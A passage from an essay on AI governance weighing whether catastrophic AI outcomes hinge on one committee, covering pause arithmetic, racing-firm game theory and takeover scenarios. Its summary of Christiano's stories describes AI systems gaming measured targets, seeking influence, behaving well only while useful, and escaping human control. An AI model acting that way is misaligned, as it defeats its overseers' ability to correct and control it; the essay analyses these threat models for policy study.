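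That test is sensible for one company, but if every developer compares its model with those already available, each release slightly raises the baseline for the next. A dozen companies could each add very little and together make something dangerous available to anyone with a laptop, without any single release being an obvious mistake.

Open weights still leave organisations unequal, because few have enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model. A committee that controlled those chips could have a large effect on frontier AI, even if it had no effect on models a few months behind.

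### Harm that needs no meeting

Several writers have described catastrophes in which no committee has to make the deciding choice. Paul Christiano described two in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019).

In Christiano's first story, AI becomes extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force wants less crime but measures reported crime, so its AI finds ways to reduce reports. At first people notice the difference and correct it. Later the systems become too complicated for anyone to follow, most of the numbers look excellent, and informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Any large reform then has to get past many AI systems, each optimizing its own numbers.

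In his second story, AI systems seek influence because doing so helped them do well in training. They behave well as long as that serves this aim. Then a war or a natural disaster disrupts the systems people depend on, one automated service after another fails, and people cannot regain control. A crisis committee would meet that week, but thousands of organisations would have made the choices that mattered years earlier, as each handed a little more of its work to AI.

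*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, locates the problem in competition between companies. In its scenario, companies adopt AI managers because their competitors have, and those that keep human managers make slower decisions and lose business. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time everyone agrees this has to stop, the companies are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them too much.

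Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome does not depend on any particular participant. Many small committees make decisions in the story, but none of them can change how it ends. If one board votes against automation, a competitor takes its customers.

Owners whose AI really did what they wanted would probably notice that they were running out of drinking water, but an owner who slowed down alone would go out of business. The owners would need a law that bound everybody, and Critch doesn't give a very strong reason why frightened people with brilliant AI advisers would fail to pass one.

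*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over governments and economies even if no AI plots against them. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. A state has an interest in healthy and educated citizens because they pay its taxes and serve in its army, and companies need workers. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens. People can still vote, but companies that employ hardly anyone can still lobby, and a state that lives on taxes from AI has good reason to listen to them. People therefore lose influence gradually, through many reasonable decisions to use the cheaper and better worker, and may have little left when they finally want to pass a law.

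Oil states give this idea some support, since governments that live on oil revenue often pay little attention to their citizens. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe would also probably take years, so voters would have several elections in which to object. But they would have no emergency to react to, and RAND's premise was that Washington mostly acts in emergencies.

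### How much one pause can delay

A committee that meets may still achieve very little if rival firms are close behind. Suppose the leading firm stops for p weeks, while its nearest rival is g weeks behind and keeps going. The pause then delays the frontier, meaning the best AI that anyone has, by at most the smaller of p and g.

If the leader's pause of p weeks is shorter than its lead of g weeks, it restarts while still ahead, and the frontier is delayed by p weeks. If the pause is longer than the lead, the rival reaches the leader's old position after g weeks and continues from there. Pausing beyond g weeks puts the leader further behind without delaying the frontier any more.

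*AI 2027* gives its leading company a two-month lead, which the team's 2026 follow-up reduces to one month.

| Length of pause | Nine-week lead | Four-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Delay of 2 weeks; leader restarts 7 ahead | Delay of 2 weeks; leader restarts 2 ahead |
| 6 weeks | Delay of 6 weeks; leader restarts 3 ahead | Delay of 4 weeks; leader restarts 2 behind |
| 26 weeks | Delay of 9 weeks; leader restarts 17 behind | Delay of 4 weeks; leader restarts 22 behind |

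The illustration assumes that the rival follows the same path at the same speed, that the leader does no useful research during the pause, and that nobody persuades or forces the rival to stop. If the leader keeps doing research, the delay is smaller, which is why Lifland estimated the effect of Anthropic's six weeks at only two or three days. If the rival has much less computing power, as the Chinese company in *AI 2027* does, it may take longer than g weeks to catch up, and the delay could exceed the limit.

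A government can delay the frontier longer than a company can because it can change g, the lead over the nearest developer that is still working. If Washington stopped every American developer at once, and the best Chinese developer was three to six months behind, the limit on the delay would rise to between 13 and 26 weeks. This is a strong argument for giving somebody legal power over all the American firms, but even a two-year pause would delay the frontier by six months at most unless China stopped too.

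### Trust between two racing firms

The rival might also choose to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh built a model to find out why.

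Two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each can stop but cannot restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Until both firms have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

The race ends fairly well if each firm knows that the other is rational and will see immediately if its rival stops. Each can then count on the other to stop too, so neither continues past the point where the danger outweighs the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A monopolist would often have stopped earlier.

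Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In real life, this might simply be a company whose leaders don't believe in the danger. In this version of the model, the danger is high enough that each of two rational firms would want to stop immediately if the other did too, and news of a stop now arrives after a delay.

The table shows what each course is worth to a firm, calculated from the numbers behind the paper's charts and an average news delay of two units of time. The values are multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time.

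| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.00 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm carries on until it has confirmation | 5.45 |
| The firm stops first, and a rational rival stops when it hears | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

Compared with racing, a firm that stops first loses 0.44 if its rival never stops (1.18 minus 0.74) and gains 2.07 if its rival is rational (3.24 minus 1.18). Stopping first is therefore worth the risk when the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44 to 2.07, or a probability of about 17%.

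If the firms have agreed to stop on the same date, each is tempted to carry on until the other has visibly stopped. A firm that keeps the agreement gains 4.55 (10 minus 5.45) over one that waits like this, provided its rival keeps the agreement too. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile even if the firm thinks there is only about a 9% chance that its rival will do the same.

These two figures divide trust into three zones. Below 9%, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17%, going first becomes attractive, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust, that chance is at most about 4%.

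The thresholds are low because disaster is so likely in the example that it arrives, on average, after one unit of time. They are not estimates for any real company. The general pattern is more useful. Surprisingly, faster news can make matters worse, because firms lose less by waiting for confirmation. With the same numbers and a probability of about 8%, an agreed stop can hold if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.56. Between those values, nobody ever stops. Slightly better monitoring between firms that barely trust each other may therefore do harm, though very good monitoring helps.

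Real pauses are not permanent, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop and restart. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of it. Firms race when the risk is low and keep roughly to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos makes this a realistic worry.

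Both models simplify a lot. They assume only two firms, which know how dangerous the technology is and care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else would find it easier to slow down. But the models do show that having few decision-makers doesn't make a decision concentrated. Neither firm can settle the outcome alone, because so much depends on what each believes about the other.

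### What would count as evidence

The two sides disagree partly about words like "normal". They also disagree about how fast AI will improve, how many rivals will be close behind the leader, how much a developer can hide and how far a president's legal powers reach. Events could settle most of these questions.

| Disagreement | Would support concentration | Would support dispersion |
|---|---|---|
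| Speed | A developer's own AI cuts the time between its model generations from months to weeks | Generations stay months apart, and reviewers keep rejecting AI's open-ended research |
| Near rivals | One developer's lead grows to a year, or the leading firms merge | Several firms stay within a month or two of one another, with open-weight models close behind |
| Secrecy | A company turns out to have used a far stronger model for many months without outsiders knowing | Staff, testers or rivals expose such models within weeks |
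| Legal power | A president closes or merges AI companies, and they comply before a court rules | Courts block such orders, or the orders lapse and the companies carry on |

Secrecy is the hardest of these to judge. If a company hides a model well, outsiders will find no sign of it, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that no such model exists.

A single committee would decide the outcome only if takeoff were fast and its organization had either a long lead or legal power over its rivals. If five companies went through a fast takeoff within a month of each other, Congress could not act in time, but no one company's vote would decide the outcome either. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project therefore depends on more than his being right about the technology. It will have failed if the leading American companies are still separate at the end of 2028, however good the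 models are by then.

Kapoor and colleagues also plan to test their own view by repeating their trials of AI models as researchers as the models improve. Even if hospitals are still running their trials by then, one of the best reasons for expecting a slow takeoff will be gone if expert reviewers begin to accept the papers the models write.
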